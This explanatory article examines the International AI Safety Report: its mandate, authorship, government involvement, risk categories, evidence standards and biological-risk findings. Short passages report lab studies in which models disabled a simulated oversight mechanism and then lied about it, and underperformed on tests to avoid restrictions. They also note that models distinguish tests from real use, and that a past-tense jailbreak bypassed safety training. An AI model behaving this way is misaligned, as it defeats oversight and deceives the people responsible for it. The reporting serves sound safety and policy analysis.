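# The International AI Safety Report as a shared scientific reference for developers and regulators

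## What is the International AI Safety Report, and where did it come from?

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring synthesis of scientific research on what the most capable AI systems can do, what could go wrong with them, and what developers and governments can do about it. The UK government commissioned the work in November 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and he is advised by experts nominated by about thirty governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The series so far consists of an interim report, two full reports and two shorter updates. They assess existing research, without adding new experiments, and set out where researchers agree and disagree, so that regulators and developers can start from the same account of the evidence.

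The International AI Safety Report was inspired by the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that periodically reviews published climate research for governments, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) by Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded. Such a review has much less established science to draw on in AI than in climate. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), described research on advanced AI as still in a period of discovery and not yet settled.

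### General-purpose AI and the frontier

The Report covers general-purpose AI, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define in the 2026 Report as AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. Roughly, a model is the trained program itself, and a system is what a company builds around one or more models, such as a chatbot with a search tool and a content filter. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all qualify, but a program that only plays chess does not. The breadth of these systems makes them useful but also hard to vet, because nobody can list in advance everything that people will ask of them. A useful skill can also be misused. In the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) give the example of coding ability, which is valuable to ordinary customers and to anyone planning a cyberattack.

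The "frontier" is the leading edge of the field. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 applied the word to highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of "today's most advanced models". The frontier therefore moves as models improve, and a model that was on it in 2023 is well behind it now. The governments also included narrow AI with potentially harmful capabilities, which would cover a sufficiently dangerous protein-design tool. The Report's stated scope includes only general-purpose AI.

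A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The UK set up the first one in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. A Frontier AI Safety Framework is a document in which a developer describes the tests and safeguards it intends to apply as its models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with such a framework by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year. The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's 2024 AI Act.

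### The Bletchley mandate

The Report began at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a joint text there, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

The Declaration covers frontier risk mostly in one paragraph. The governments saw danger mainly from people misusing the models on purpose and from developers failing to keep the models in line with human intent. They attributed part of the problem to the fact that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their abilities hard to predict. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier systems might amplify risks such as disinformation. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm",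 whether deliberate or unintentional. Elsewhere they acknowledged a broader set of concerns, including bias, privacy, human rights and accountability. How much of that broader set the Report covers has changed from one edition to the next.

The governments then set an agenda with two parts. Together, they would identify AI safety risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them, which they would keep current as capabilities grew. Each government would also develop its own policies in light of those risks, and national approaches might differ. This division helps explain why the Report covers the science of AI risks and leaves policy to governments.

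The Declaration itself contains no mention of a report. The mandate is in a separate one-page statement that the summit's chair issued on 2 November, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). It lists the same governments plus Mexico and records that they had agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on frontier AI. The terms were brief:

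- The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to chair the work and undertook to supply the secretariat.
- A group of leading AI academics would support him, and an Expert Advisory Panel of country representatives would advise.
- The report would summarise the best existing research and identify priorities for more, without producing new material.
- It would cover a "narrowly defined scope", the risks and capabilities of frontier models.
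- It would make no policy or regulatory recommendations, though it should inform policymaking at home and internationally.
- It would come out before the next summit.

The statement gave the Report a weak mandate. It set no budget, and no government promised to act on the findings or even to respond to them. Legally, the Report is a British commission that other governments agreed to support, so any authority it has must come from the quality of the work and from who takes part. The statement also described only a single report with a single deadline. The later editions are based mainly on the governments' stated wish to sustain the shared understanding as capabilities increased.

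The UK launched the project as the "State of the Science" report. By the time it announced the advisory panel, it had renamed the project the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety, according to *30 countries to contribute to international scientific report on advanced AI safety*. The interim edition used a slight variant of that title, and the first full report adopted the present name in January 2025. Although the report had added "Safety" to its name, the summits dropped the word from theirs. Bletchley hosted an "AI Safety Summit", while Paris held an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit".

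### The series so far

| Publication | Date | Occasion | Length | Contributors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 90 pages before the references | 75 | First survey of capabilities, risks and technical remedies |
| 2025 Report | 29 January 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Nearly 300 pages | 96 | First full edition, with a wide range of risks |
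| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | Between editions | Short report | Chair, 18 writers, 23 senior advisers | New capabilities and what they imply for risk |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Between editions | Short report | Chair, 13 writers, 23 senior advisers | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| 2026 Report | 3 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, India | 220 pages | Over 100 | Second full edition, limited to emerging risks |

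The headcounts for the interim and full reports are approximate and include advisers and government nominees as well as writers. The UK government's official web page for the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), credits 100 experts, but the report itself credits 96. The page count for that edition comes from a critique of it, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing by the think tank BISI, gives 220 pages and 1,451 references for the next edition.

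Each of the three larger publications came out shortly before a summit and opens with forewords by Bengio, a British minister and a minister from the country hosting that summit (South Korea, then France, then India). In the foreword to the 2025 Report, Clara Chappaz of France and Peter Kyle of the UK called it "a global reference point" for leaders and decision-makers. This is a more ambitious aim than that of the 2023 statement, which was only to help inform policy.

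Summits take place about once a year, but AI develops faster. In the First Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained that they were issuing shorter reports between editions because significant changes can happen within months, and sometimes within weeks.

The main text shrank from 229 pages in the 2025 Report to 156 in the 2026 Report because the team narrowed its scope. The 2025 Report had sections on bias, environmental harm, privacy and copyright, most of which had already featured in the interim edition. Bengio writes in his foreword to the 2026 Report that, after extensive consultation, the team narrowed the focus to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI capabilities. He argues that careful analysis is worth more there because uncertainty is high, and that a narrower Report leaves room for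 other assessments, including that of the UN's new scientific panel on AI. Bengio and colleagues also support the choice by quoting the Bletchley Declaration's sentence about risks at the frontier. The narrower scope brings the 2026 Report closer to the original commission than the 2025 Report was. The series' treatment of copyright and energy use is in the 2025 Report.

### Three questions and no recommendations

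Both full editions devote a part to each of the same three questions, which Bengio (2025) lists in *International AI Safety Report*: what can general-purpose AI do, what risks come with it, and what techniques exist to mitigate those risks? The interim report was organized more loosely, with a separate chapter on methods for assessing AI systems and a short section on differing views. Bengio says the team restructured the full report to make it more relevant to policymakers.

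The questions shifted a little in 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, gives the first as what these systems can do today and how their capabilities might change. The third is now broader. The last part of the 2025 report, "Technical approaches to risk management", dealt mainly with methods such as training safer models and monitoring their behaviour. The 2026 version, "Risk management", also covers institutional problems, company practices and the ability of societies to absorb harm when safeguards fail. This version is probably more useful to regulators, since much of what they can require of a company is organisational.

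The International AI Safety Report deliberately gives little space to benefits. Each edition acknowledges that general-purpose AI can do a great deal of good, and the first full edition states explicitly that it does not attempt a complete assessment of AI's effects on society.

The rule against policy recommendations dates from the founding statement and still applies. The 2026 Report records that 12 companies published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks in 2025, that most such risk management remains voluntary, and that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into law. It also reports that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use. One legislator could take these findings as grounds for making the frameworks compulsory, while another could conclude that a law built on unreliable tests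 would achieve little. The Report leaves that choice to them, which makes it easier for governments with very different approaches to AI to support the same document. Anyone who cites the Report in favour of a particular rule is adding their own policy judgement to its findings.

### The next edition

As of early December 2026, the 2026 Report is ten months old and still the latest publication in the series. No third full edition has been publicly announced. No Key Update has appeared since February, whereas both of the 2025 updates were out by the end of November 2025.

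Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The organisers have tended to publish the report shortly before a summit, so a third edition might arrive in late spring 2027, though this is a guess.

The longer-term arrangements are also provisional. In early 2025 the UK government said that it would provide the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a suitable international home for the Report, and that Bengio would remain Chair for 2025. The government's page also directs readers to the series' own website for "updates and future reports", so it expected more to follow. Bengio also led the 2026 Report, and the secretariat was still partly British when it came out. He has also become co-chair of the UN Scientific Panel, which released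 a preliminary report in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

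## Who writes the Report, and what does government backing mean?

Thirty-three researchers wrote the 2026 Report under its Chair, Yoshua Bengio: two lead writers (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl), three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Most of them work at universities, think tanks or small research organisations, and one works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a research funder that the British government set up. None lists an AI developer as an employer. Some contributors, including Bengio, also helped draft the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for providers of general-purpose AI models.

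### From first draft to final text

Outside specialists read the early drafts. The writers then put together a consolidated draft of the whole Report and send it to a wider set of reviewers:

- the Expert Advisory Panel of official nominees
- 24 Senior Advisers, who are prominent researchers such as the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell
- 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI
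- 30 civil-society organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and RAND

About 70 more people reviewed the 2026 edition informally. The writers and the Chair consider all the comments and adopt them "where appropriate", so no reviewer has a veto.

Companies did not review the interim edition. Bengio explained in May 2024 that he had left them out to avoid conflicts of interest. He then invited them to submit evidence for the next edition, because they drive most of the advances in capability and publish research on risk. In the 2025 Report, Bengio thanks Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft among other reviewers, and OpenAI joined them for 2026. Zhipu, the only Chinese developer on the 2025 list, is not on the 2026 list.

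A company that sees the draft can correct mistakes about its own models, which outsiders often cannot check. It can also argue for gentler wording about its practices. The 2026 Report names its reviewers but does not record what they asked for, so readers cannot tell how often either happened. The reference list does mark which evidence came from companies.

The civil-society review of the 2026 Report was not entirely external. SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Alan Turing Institute and the Carnegie Endowment each reviewed it and also had a researcher among the Report's writers.

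### Who decides when reviewers disagree

The rules for settling disputes are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short statement of principles and procedures. The Chair has the final say on the scope of the Report, on who writes it and on its content, down to the wording. The Panel's role is to advise him, in these steps:

1. The Panel meets at least twice while a report is in preparation. The Chair runs the meetings, and the members comment on drafts.
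2. The secretariat collects the comments and coordinates the edits.
3. The Chair and the secretariat try to bring the members to a consensus.
4. If they fail, the Chair decides.
5. The members see a near-final version. Anyone who still disagrees can have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

A panel member can therefore put an objection on the record but cannot block or rewrite a sentence.

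These procedures formally cover only the interim report and the first full edition, and the UK committed to reviewing them before any later edition. The UK government was still directing readers to them in July 2025, while the second edition was being prepared. The 2026 Report describes a process consistent with these procedures but places the emphasis differently, stating that the writing team, under the Chair's leadership, "jointly" had full discretion over the content.

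This is a lot of authority for one person, and Bengio is not neutral, since he has warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, drew on a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School held that July. Among the limitations of the process, they noted that the UK had set the procedures unilaterally and given the Chair full editorial control. The UK government (2025) later described the procedures as agreed by the Chair and the Panel. Both accounts could be right if British officials drafted the rules and the nominees then accepted them. The paper is hardly hostile, since two of its co-authors, Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, have also written for the Report.

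The main checks on the Chair are public. Well-known researchers could withdraw their names from the document, and a panel member can publish a dissent.

### What the governments have agreed to

News coverage tends to describe the Report as backed by 30 countries. The press release for the 2026 edition, which the Australian news agency AAP carried, also used "backed" for the Expert Advisory Panel. The number is slightly wrong for 2026. The phrase in the Report is "over 30 countries and international organisations", and Bengio and colleagues list 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN in the abstract. The word "backed" is a bigger problem because it can suggest several quite different things.

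| What "backed" might mean | Is it true of the 2026 Report? |
|---|---|
| Governments commissioned the work and supplied staff | Only the UK did |
| Governments nominated a panel member | Yes, 29 of them |
| Governments gave technical feedback | Yes, through their nominees |
| Governments endorse the conclusions | No |

Britain has a much larger role than anyone else. It commissioned the Report and owns the copyright. Its AI Security Institute supplies nine of the 14 people in the secretariat, and Mila supplies the other five. Bengio writes in the 2025 Report that the UK agreed to give the scientists complete independence, and that this mattered to him. Some caution is still sensible, because under the 2024 procedures the secretariat advises the Chair on whom to appoint as writers and handles the edits after the Panel has commented. Most of its staff also work for an institute that tests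 the kind of models the Report describes.

Governments nominate very different kinds of people. On the list the UK government published in July 2025, Japan's nominee was the chief technology officer of Sony, Chile's was a university academic and Türkiye's was a director general in the industry ministry. The EU's nominee was an adviser at the European AI Office, so a regulator had someone reading the drafts. A serving official may well clear comments with a ministry first, but a professor or a Sony executive probably does not. When comments aren't cleared, the nominee's opinion of a draft is weak evidence of the government's.

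According to the 2026 Report, the Panel provided "technical feedback only". The British list adds a duty for members to share and promote the findings in their own countries. This goes somewhat beyond feedback, but a government can circulate a scientific report without adopting it. Australia's industry department does roughly this on its website, where it names Australia's representative on the Panel, Liming Zhu of the national science agency CSIRO, and describes the Report as the work of independent experts.

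Taking part does not mean that a government endorses the Report's conclusions. The 2026 disclaimer states that the Report "does not necessarily represent the views of" the Chair, any individual contributor or any of the governments that supported it. Earlier publications, as late as the First Key Update in October 2025, left out "necessarily". The new wording doesn't commit the governments to anything more, but it is more believable, since Bengio had the final say over the text as Chair and presumably agrees with most of it.

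The author list makes this slightly less clear. The version of the 2026 Report that researchers cite names 92 authors, about a third of whom are panel members, and several of those members hold government posts. A reader who sees an official from the European AI Office in the byline could easily assume that the Commission helped write the text, but the official's role was to comment on it.

A regulator can accurately write that experts nominated by 29 governments had the chance to review the 2026 Report, but not that 29 governments agree with it.

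### Why governments do not approve the text

The UK government drew on the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) for the Report's procedures, but left out government approval of the text, which gives the IPCC much of its political weight. Scientists write the IPCC's long assessments, and representatives of 195 member states then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, as Pouget and colleagues describe. No government approves any line of the International AI Safety Report, including the executive summary.

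The IPCC's method is slow, taking five to seven years from start to finish according to Pouget and colleagues. At that pace, an assessment that began when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would come out in late 2027 at the earliest. Bengio's team published the interim report about six months after the UK commissioned it. For the 2025 Report, the writers stopped work on 5 December 2024 and published on 29 January 2025. Between those dates, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had scored far higher than earlier models on several difficult tests. Bengio added a signed note advising readers to keep these results in mind when reading the risk assessments. Adding such a note would have been much harder if 30 governments had already negotiated the text.

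Government approval can also make a report less candid. Critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts to reach a political compromise. Pouget and colleagues think this danger is greatest where uncertainty is high, for example in estimating the likelihood of future scenarios. Much of the International AI Safety Report concerns questions of that kind. It is hard to imagine the American, Chinese and French governments agreeing, word by word, on how likely people are to lose control of an advanced AI system.

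The IPCC gets political commitment in exchange. Because governments have accepted every sentence of the summary, they can use the findings directly in national policy and international agreements, and they presumably find it awkward to dispute the science later. The negotiation is also useful because the officials who take part go on to work on related policy at home and in other international bodies. The International AI Safety Report requires much less of governments and so commits them to much less, which means a minister who dislikes a finding can correctly say that the government never agreed to it.

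There are intermediate designs. In IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity, governments help set the scope of an assessment and approve its summary, but they usually review the text in less detail than IPCC members do. Pouget and colleagues doubted that any single process could be fast, rigorous and politically binding. They proposed a broad UN assessment every few years, with governments closely involved, and a separate annual report on advanced AI led by independent scientists. The International AI Safety Report is already close to that annual report, although Pouget and colleagues also wanted it to include more of the world and have a permanent home.

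The Report probably serves its purpose better without requiring governments' approval, because AI changes so quickly that the text would often be out of date before they approved it. Its findings still need another route into policy, since participation alone does not oblige a government to use them.

### Disagreement among the contributors

Panel members have made little visible use of their right to dissent. The interim report has a page of differing views, but both entries come from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. Seoighe found the general tone "excessively negative". He worried that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did, and that this would weaken the report's influence on policymakers. He also wanted later editions to assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the information ecosystem, and he considered the lack of attention to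 human rights assessments a significant omission. The 2026 Report has moved further from what he asked for on human rights, leaving the subject mainly to other assessments.

Neither full edition has a section for differing views. The published documents do not show whether this is because the Panel reached consensus or because members with remaining objections did not think a formal dissent was worth the effort.

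The contributors acknowledge in general terms that they disagree. In both the interim report and the 2025 Report, the experts say they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", about what general-purpose AI can do, what the risks are and how well the remedies work. The 2026 Report describes a high degree of convergence on its core findings, although the experts still disagree on some questions.

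Some of this disagreement exists within the team. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has been a Senior Adviser since the interim edition, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group for both full editions. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that AI will transform society gradually, over decades, as electricity did, and they are sceptical of predictions that it will soon escape human control. Hinton, also a Senior Adviser, has warned that AI could wipe out humanity.

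The Report is harder to dismiss as the work of people who were already alarmed because its contributors include both camps. But citing Narayanan or Kapoor as supporters of a particular finding would be a mistake, because contributors do not sign off on each claim. The procedures allow only the government nominees on the Panel to have a dissent recorded, so an adviser or writer who objects to the final wording has to say so elsewhere.

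### The United States leaves the Panel

Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce was the US nominee for both the interim report and the 2025 Report. After the change of president in January 2025, the British list of July 2025 still named a US member for the second edition, Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel in the same department. The First Key Update described a panel from 30 countries in October 2025. When the 2026 Report came out in February, the panel was down to 29 countries because the United States was no longer on it.

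Bengio confirmed at the time that the US had given feedback on earlier versions of the Report but had declined to sign the final one. "Sign" is a loose term, since governments do not approve the text, but neither the US nor its nominee appears in the published version. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment, so it is unclear whether officials objected to something in the Report or did not want to be part of an international project. The US had completed its withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before.

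US officials' public statements fit a general aversion to international AI bodies better than a disagreement with specific findings. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) set out the position of the White House science office, which he directs: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He spoke later in the month the Report appeared but did not mention it. Washington also opposed the UN's new Scientific Panel. Kratsios did criticise AI policy that focuses on "safety and speculative risks", a description he might well apply to parts of the Report, so an objection to its content remains possible.

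The aversion has limits. The US signed the declaration from the Delhi summit, along with 91 countries and international organisations, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. It had refused to join the equivalent statement in Paris a year earlier. In June 2026 a senior State Department official saw potential benefits in working with other countries on some issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The administration still opposed working with international governing bodies on AI frameworks.

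The withdrawal probably did little damage to the science, because researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton helped write the 2026 Report and the largest American developers reviewed it. The political effect is harder to judge. If a place on the Panel implied only technical feedback, a government would have little reason to give it up at the last stage, after commenting on the drafts. At least one government therefore seems to have regarded being named as a form of endorsement, despite the disclaimer.

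China remains on the Panel, where its nominee, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has served since the interim edition. Two of the Senior Advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. China's membership, like that of the other 28 countries, does not mean that its government accepts the findings, but it still gives the government a formal way to comment on the next draft. The US government, which has authority over most of the leading developers, has given up that opportunity for now.

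## How does the Report classify risks and reach a finding?

The Report sorts risks into three categories by how the harm comes about. In malicious use, someone deliberately uses a general-purpose AI system to harm others. In a malfunction, the system causes harm that nobody wanted. Systemic risks come from very many people and organisations adopting the technology, and can arise even if each system works as intended. The 2024 interim report already used these categories. The 2025 Report placed 13 risks under them, and the 2026 Report placed eight.

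| Category | 2025 Report | 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| Malicious use | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
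| Malfunctions | Bias | No section |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts |
| Systemic risks | Global divide in AI research and development | No section |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration and single points of failure | No section, though single points of failure appear among the policy challenges |
| Systemic risks | Environment | No section |
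| Systemic risks | Privacy | No section |
| Systemic risks | Copyright infringement | No section |
| Systemic risks | No section | Risks to human autonomy |

Human autonomy is the only risk that gained its own section in the 2026 Report. The section covers skills people lose because they stop practising them, over-reliance on AI advice, and emotional dependence on chatbots. The 2025 Report ended its risk chapter with a section on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The 2026 Report moved this material to the part on risk management, which seems a better place for it because open release makes other risks larger or smaller and is not a harm in itself.

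### The narrowing to emerging risks

The systemic category shrank most, from six risks to two. The Report dropped its sections on the divide between countries in AI research and on the concentration of the market in a few companies, as well as those on bias, environmental harm, privacy and copyright.

The 2026 Report still covers some of this material elsewhere, including the danger that a fault in one widely used model could affect healthcare, finance and education at once. It also cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. But it no longer has a section that assesses how serious bias is, how good the evidence for it is, or which remedies work.

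Bengio gives two reasons for the change, uncertainty at the frontier and the existence of other assessments. The introduction adds that policymakers face the "evidence dilemma" most acutely where scientific understanding is thinnest. This is a fair point, since a regulator can turn to a large literature on algorithmic discrimination but has far fewer places to find a sober summary of the evidence on loss of control.

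The choice of which risks to keep is not very consistent, though. In the key findings of the 2025 Report, Bengio listed five kinds of harm as already well established: scams, sexual imagery of people who did not consent or of children, biased outputs, unreliable answers and privacy violations. The 2026 Report kept all of these except bias and privacy. A focus on frontier AI cannot explain the difference, because making a sexual deepfake does not require a frontier model. The 2026 Report also dropped the environmental section, even though energy use grows with the computing power that developers use to advance the frontier.

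Pointing to other assessments to justify the narrower scope also depends on those assessments covering the remaining risks. Bengio and colleagues name only the UN Scientific Panel, whose members the General Assembly appointed in the same month the 2026 Report came out. The eight risks therefore make a poor checklist for a regulator with a broad remit, since a harm missing from the list may be better documented than one on it. The narrower scope suits readers who mainly want to know about the most capable models.

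### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The Report and the EU AI Act give the term "systemic risk" almost opposite meanings. The Report's glossary defines systemic risks as those that arise from the way AI changes human behaviour, organisations or social structures, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.

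The Report and the Act use the term "systemic risk" differently. The Report classes the risk that a model could help someone build a biological weapon as malicious use. Under the Act it is a systemic risk, and the EU's Code of Practice names it as one. A central example of a systemic risk in the Report is firms across the economy hiring fewer junior staff because they have all adopted AI tools. This would be hard to fit into the Act's definition, because the effect need not depend on the exceptional abilities of any particular model.

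Because the Report and the EU's AI Act define systemic risk differently, a reader can take the opposite meaning from a sentence. Bengio and colleagues write that layered safeguards mainly address accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may play less of a role in managing systemic risks. An EU official who read this with the Act's definition in mind would conclude that layered safeguards do little against biological weapons, when the sentence means that they do little about problems such as unemployment. The 2026 Report warns about the two definitions in a footnote to the introduction and in the glossary, but not beside that sentence. Anyone who uses a statement about systemic risk from the Report in an EU document would do better to name the specific risk.

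### From evidence to a finding

Each risk section of the 2026 Report opens with a box of key information, usually five or six bullet points, which contains most of the quotable findings. The main text then sets out the evidence, and short passages follow under fixed headings: updates since January 2025, evidence gaps, mitigations, and challenges for policymakers. The Report uses evidence published before December 2025.

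The labour market section shows why these parts need to be read together. Under key information, Bengio and colleagues include an estimate that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies, and 40% in emerging ones, are exposed to general-purpose AI. Under updates, they report new studies from Denmark and the United States that found no effect on overall employment, and others that found falling employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations. Under evidence gaps, they acknowledge that most studies rely on "exposure", meaning what AI could technically do in a job, because data on actual use are scarce. Anyone who quotes the 60% figure without that caveat presents a measure of what AI could do as a forecast of job losses. The final heading covers the trade-off between productivity and displaced workers.

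The kind of evidence varies a good deal by risk. Where harm is already happening, the Report can use incidents. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in a computer intrusion. An incident report like this establishes that something happened but not how common it is. A rise in recorded cyberattacks could reflect help from AI or better detection, and Bengio and colleagues say the available sources rarely show which.

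Experiments are better at isolating a cause, but they take place in artificial conditions. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistaken suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Much of the evidence on loss of control also comes from the laboratory. In one test, researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. The researchers designed the test to see whether this could happen, so the result is weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

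To assess future risks, the Report has to rely on modelling and theory. It uses four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to accelerating progress, and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its account of loss of control is largely an argument about conditions. An AI system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. Laboratory tests can examine parts of this scenario, but nobody can test all of it in an experiment, and the Report does not assign a probability to loss of control.

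Readers also have to interpret the Report's confidence terms. In the IPCC's climate reports, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. The 2026 Report's glossary has no such scale, and the Report instead gives reasons for its wording case by case. It says AI "very likely" contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes, because the task is clearly within the systems' abilities and several sources report criminals using them. In its assessment, AI's contribution to the theft of data and passwords has been limited and probably secondary to other factors. These reasons are more useful than a bare adjective, and precise probabilities would often be spurious here, but two regulators could still read "likely" as quite different odds.

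### The asterisk beside company sources

Much of the evidence comes from the companies that make the systems. To help readers spot it, Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside what they call industry-affiliated references, which are papers published by a for-profit AI company or papers where more than half of the authors are affiliated with one. This rule is easy to apply but misses some industry influence. It doesn't mark a paper with exactly half of its authors in industry, or a university study that a company paid for.

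The share of sources marked with an asterisk differs between topics. It is 6% in the labour market section (3 of 54 references) and 22% in the section on biological and chemical risks (18 of 81).

Even 22% understates the companies' role in the biology section, because a count gives every reference the same weight. Many of the unmarked sources concern matters such as disease surveillance or the screening of DNA orders. Company sources dominate on the central question of what the leading models can do. All five references for the statement that developers could not rule out their models helping novices have an asterisk, as do all four sources for the chart that compares models with human experts on weapons-related tests.

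Evidence marked with an asterisk is still worth considering. When a company reports that its own model may be dangerous, it commits itself to safeguards that cost money and annoy some customers, which makes the claim more believable. But companies may also welcome a reputation for building very powerful models. It is sensible to look for an independent study of the same thing, and in biology there is at least one.

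### The evaluation gap and the information gap

Companies test a model before release partly to find out whether it is dangerous. The evaluation gap is the failure of such tests to predict reliably how useful or risky the model will be in real use. Bengio and colleagues describe several causes:

- Many tests do not measure the skill they are supposed to measure. A model can get a multiple-choice question right by a shortcut, or because the question was in its training data.
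- Behaviour in use can change without any change in the test score. When researchers retrained models to sound warmer, the models became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed similar.
- Testers cannot think of everything. Some users have got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.
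- Models sometimes underperform on tests. In some experiments, they scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.

Tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. Models tend to be less useful in practice than their benchmark scores suggest, so a high score does not establish that anyone could do harm with the model. In cybersecurity, though, outsiders have reportedly gotten better results from some models than pre-release testing had found, by adding software that helped the models carry out the task. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

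Outsiders also know much less about a model than its developer does. The developer knows what data went into the model, which safety problems came up during training and how the model did on internal tests, but publishes only part of this. Some secrecy is legitimate, such as to protect trade secrets or keep a model secure, but the missing information can matter a great deal for safety. Researchers have found that filtering the training data can prevent a model from acquiring dangerous biological knowledge, and outsiders who know nothing about the data cannot tell whether a developer has tried this.

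External researchers can rarely repeat a developer's work, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. Companies also have internal models more capable than the ones they sell, so external researchers may be studying an outdated system.

The International AI Safety Report notes some improvement. Open-weight releases let more researchers examine capable models directly, although at the end of 2025 the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. Several jurisdictions have introduced rules on transparency and incident reporting, but these were too new to judge when the Report was written.

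### A worked example: biological and chemical weapons

Researchers can't directly test whether general-purpose AI makes it easier to produce a biological or chemical weapon, because the experiment would be dangerous and might break national law or an arms treaty. Instead, they ask models written questions or give people a harmless task that resembles part of the real one. In an uplift study, they compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. The difference between the groups' results is the "uplift".

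The 2025 Report bases its finding mostly on models' written plans and answers. GPT-4, released in 2023, correctly answered 60–75% of a set of relevant questions, but plans made with the models of that period were not significantly better than plans made with the internet alone. Evaluators rated plans from OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, above those of experts with a PhD 72% of the time. They preferred o1's laboratory instructions to PhD-written ones 80% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4. o1 also found errors in laboratory plans with 73% accuracy, up from 57%.

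OpenAI concluded that o1 could meaningfully help experts plan the reproduction of known biological threats, and raised its assessment of the model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". It had not tested how useful o1 was to novices, and no one had published a test of how well novices did laboratory work under a model's instruction. The definition of "novice" also varied between studies, from any member of the public to people with a bachelor's degree in the field. In the 2025 Report, Bengio therefore concluded that models could produce detailed plans, but not that novices could carry them out, since the work still took expertise, materials and practical skill.

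The information gap was already visible in that edition. A recent model had scored 100% on simulated tasks about mass production and 80% on tasks about delivery. The writers could not tell how well the tests reflected the practical difficulties, which have caused even state weapons programmes to fail, because they lacked details of the tests.

The 2026 Report cites evidence closer to practice, including a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Troubleshooting draws on practical knowledge that people usually gain by working in a lab, and the lack of it is one of the things that holds novices back. The study's citation has no asterisk, so the study gives some independent support to the companies' own results.

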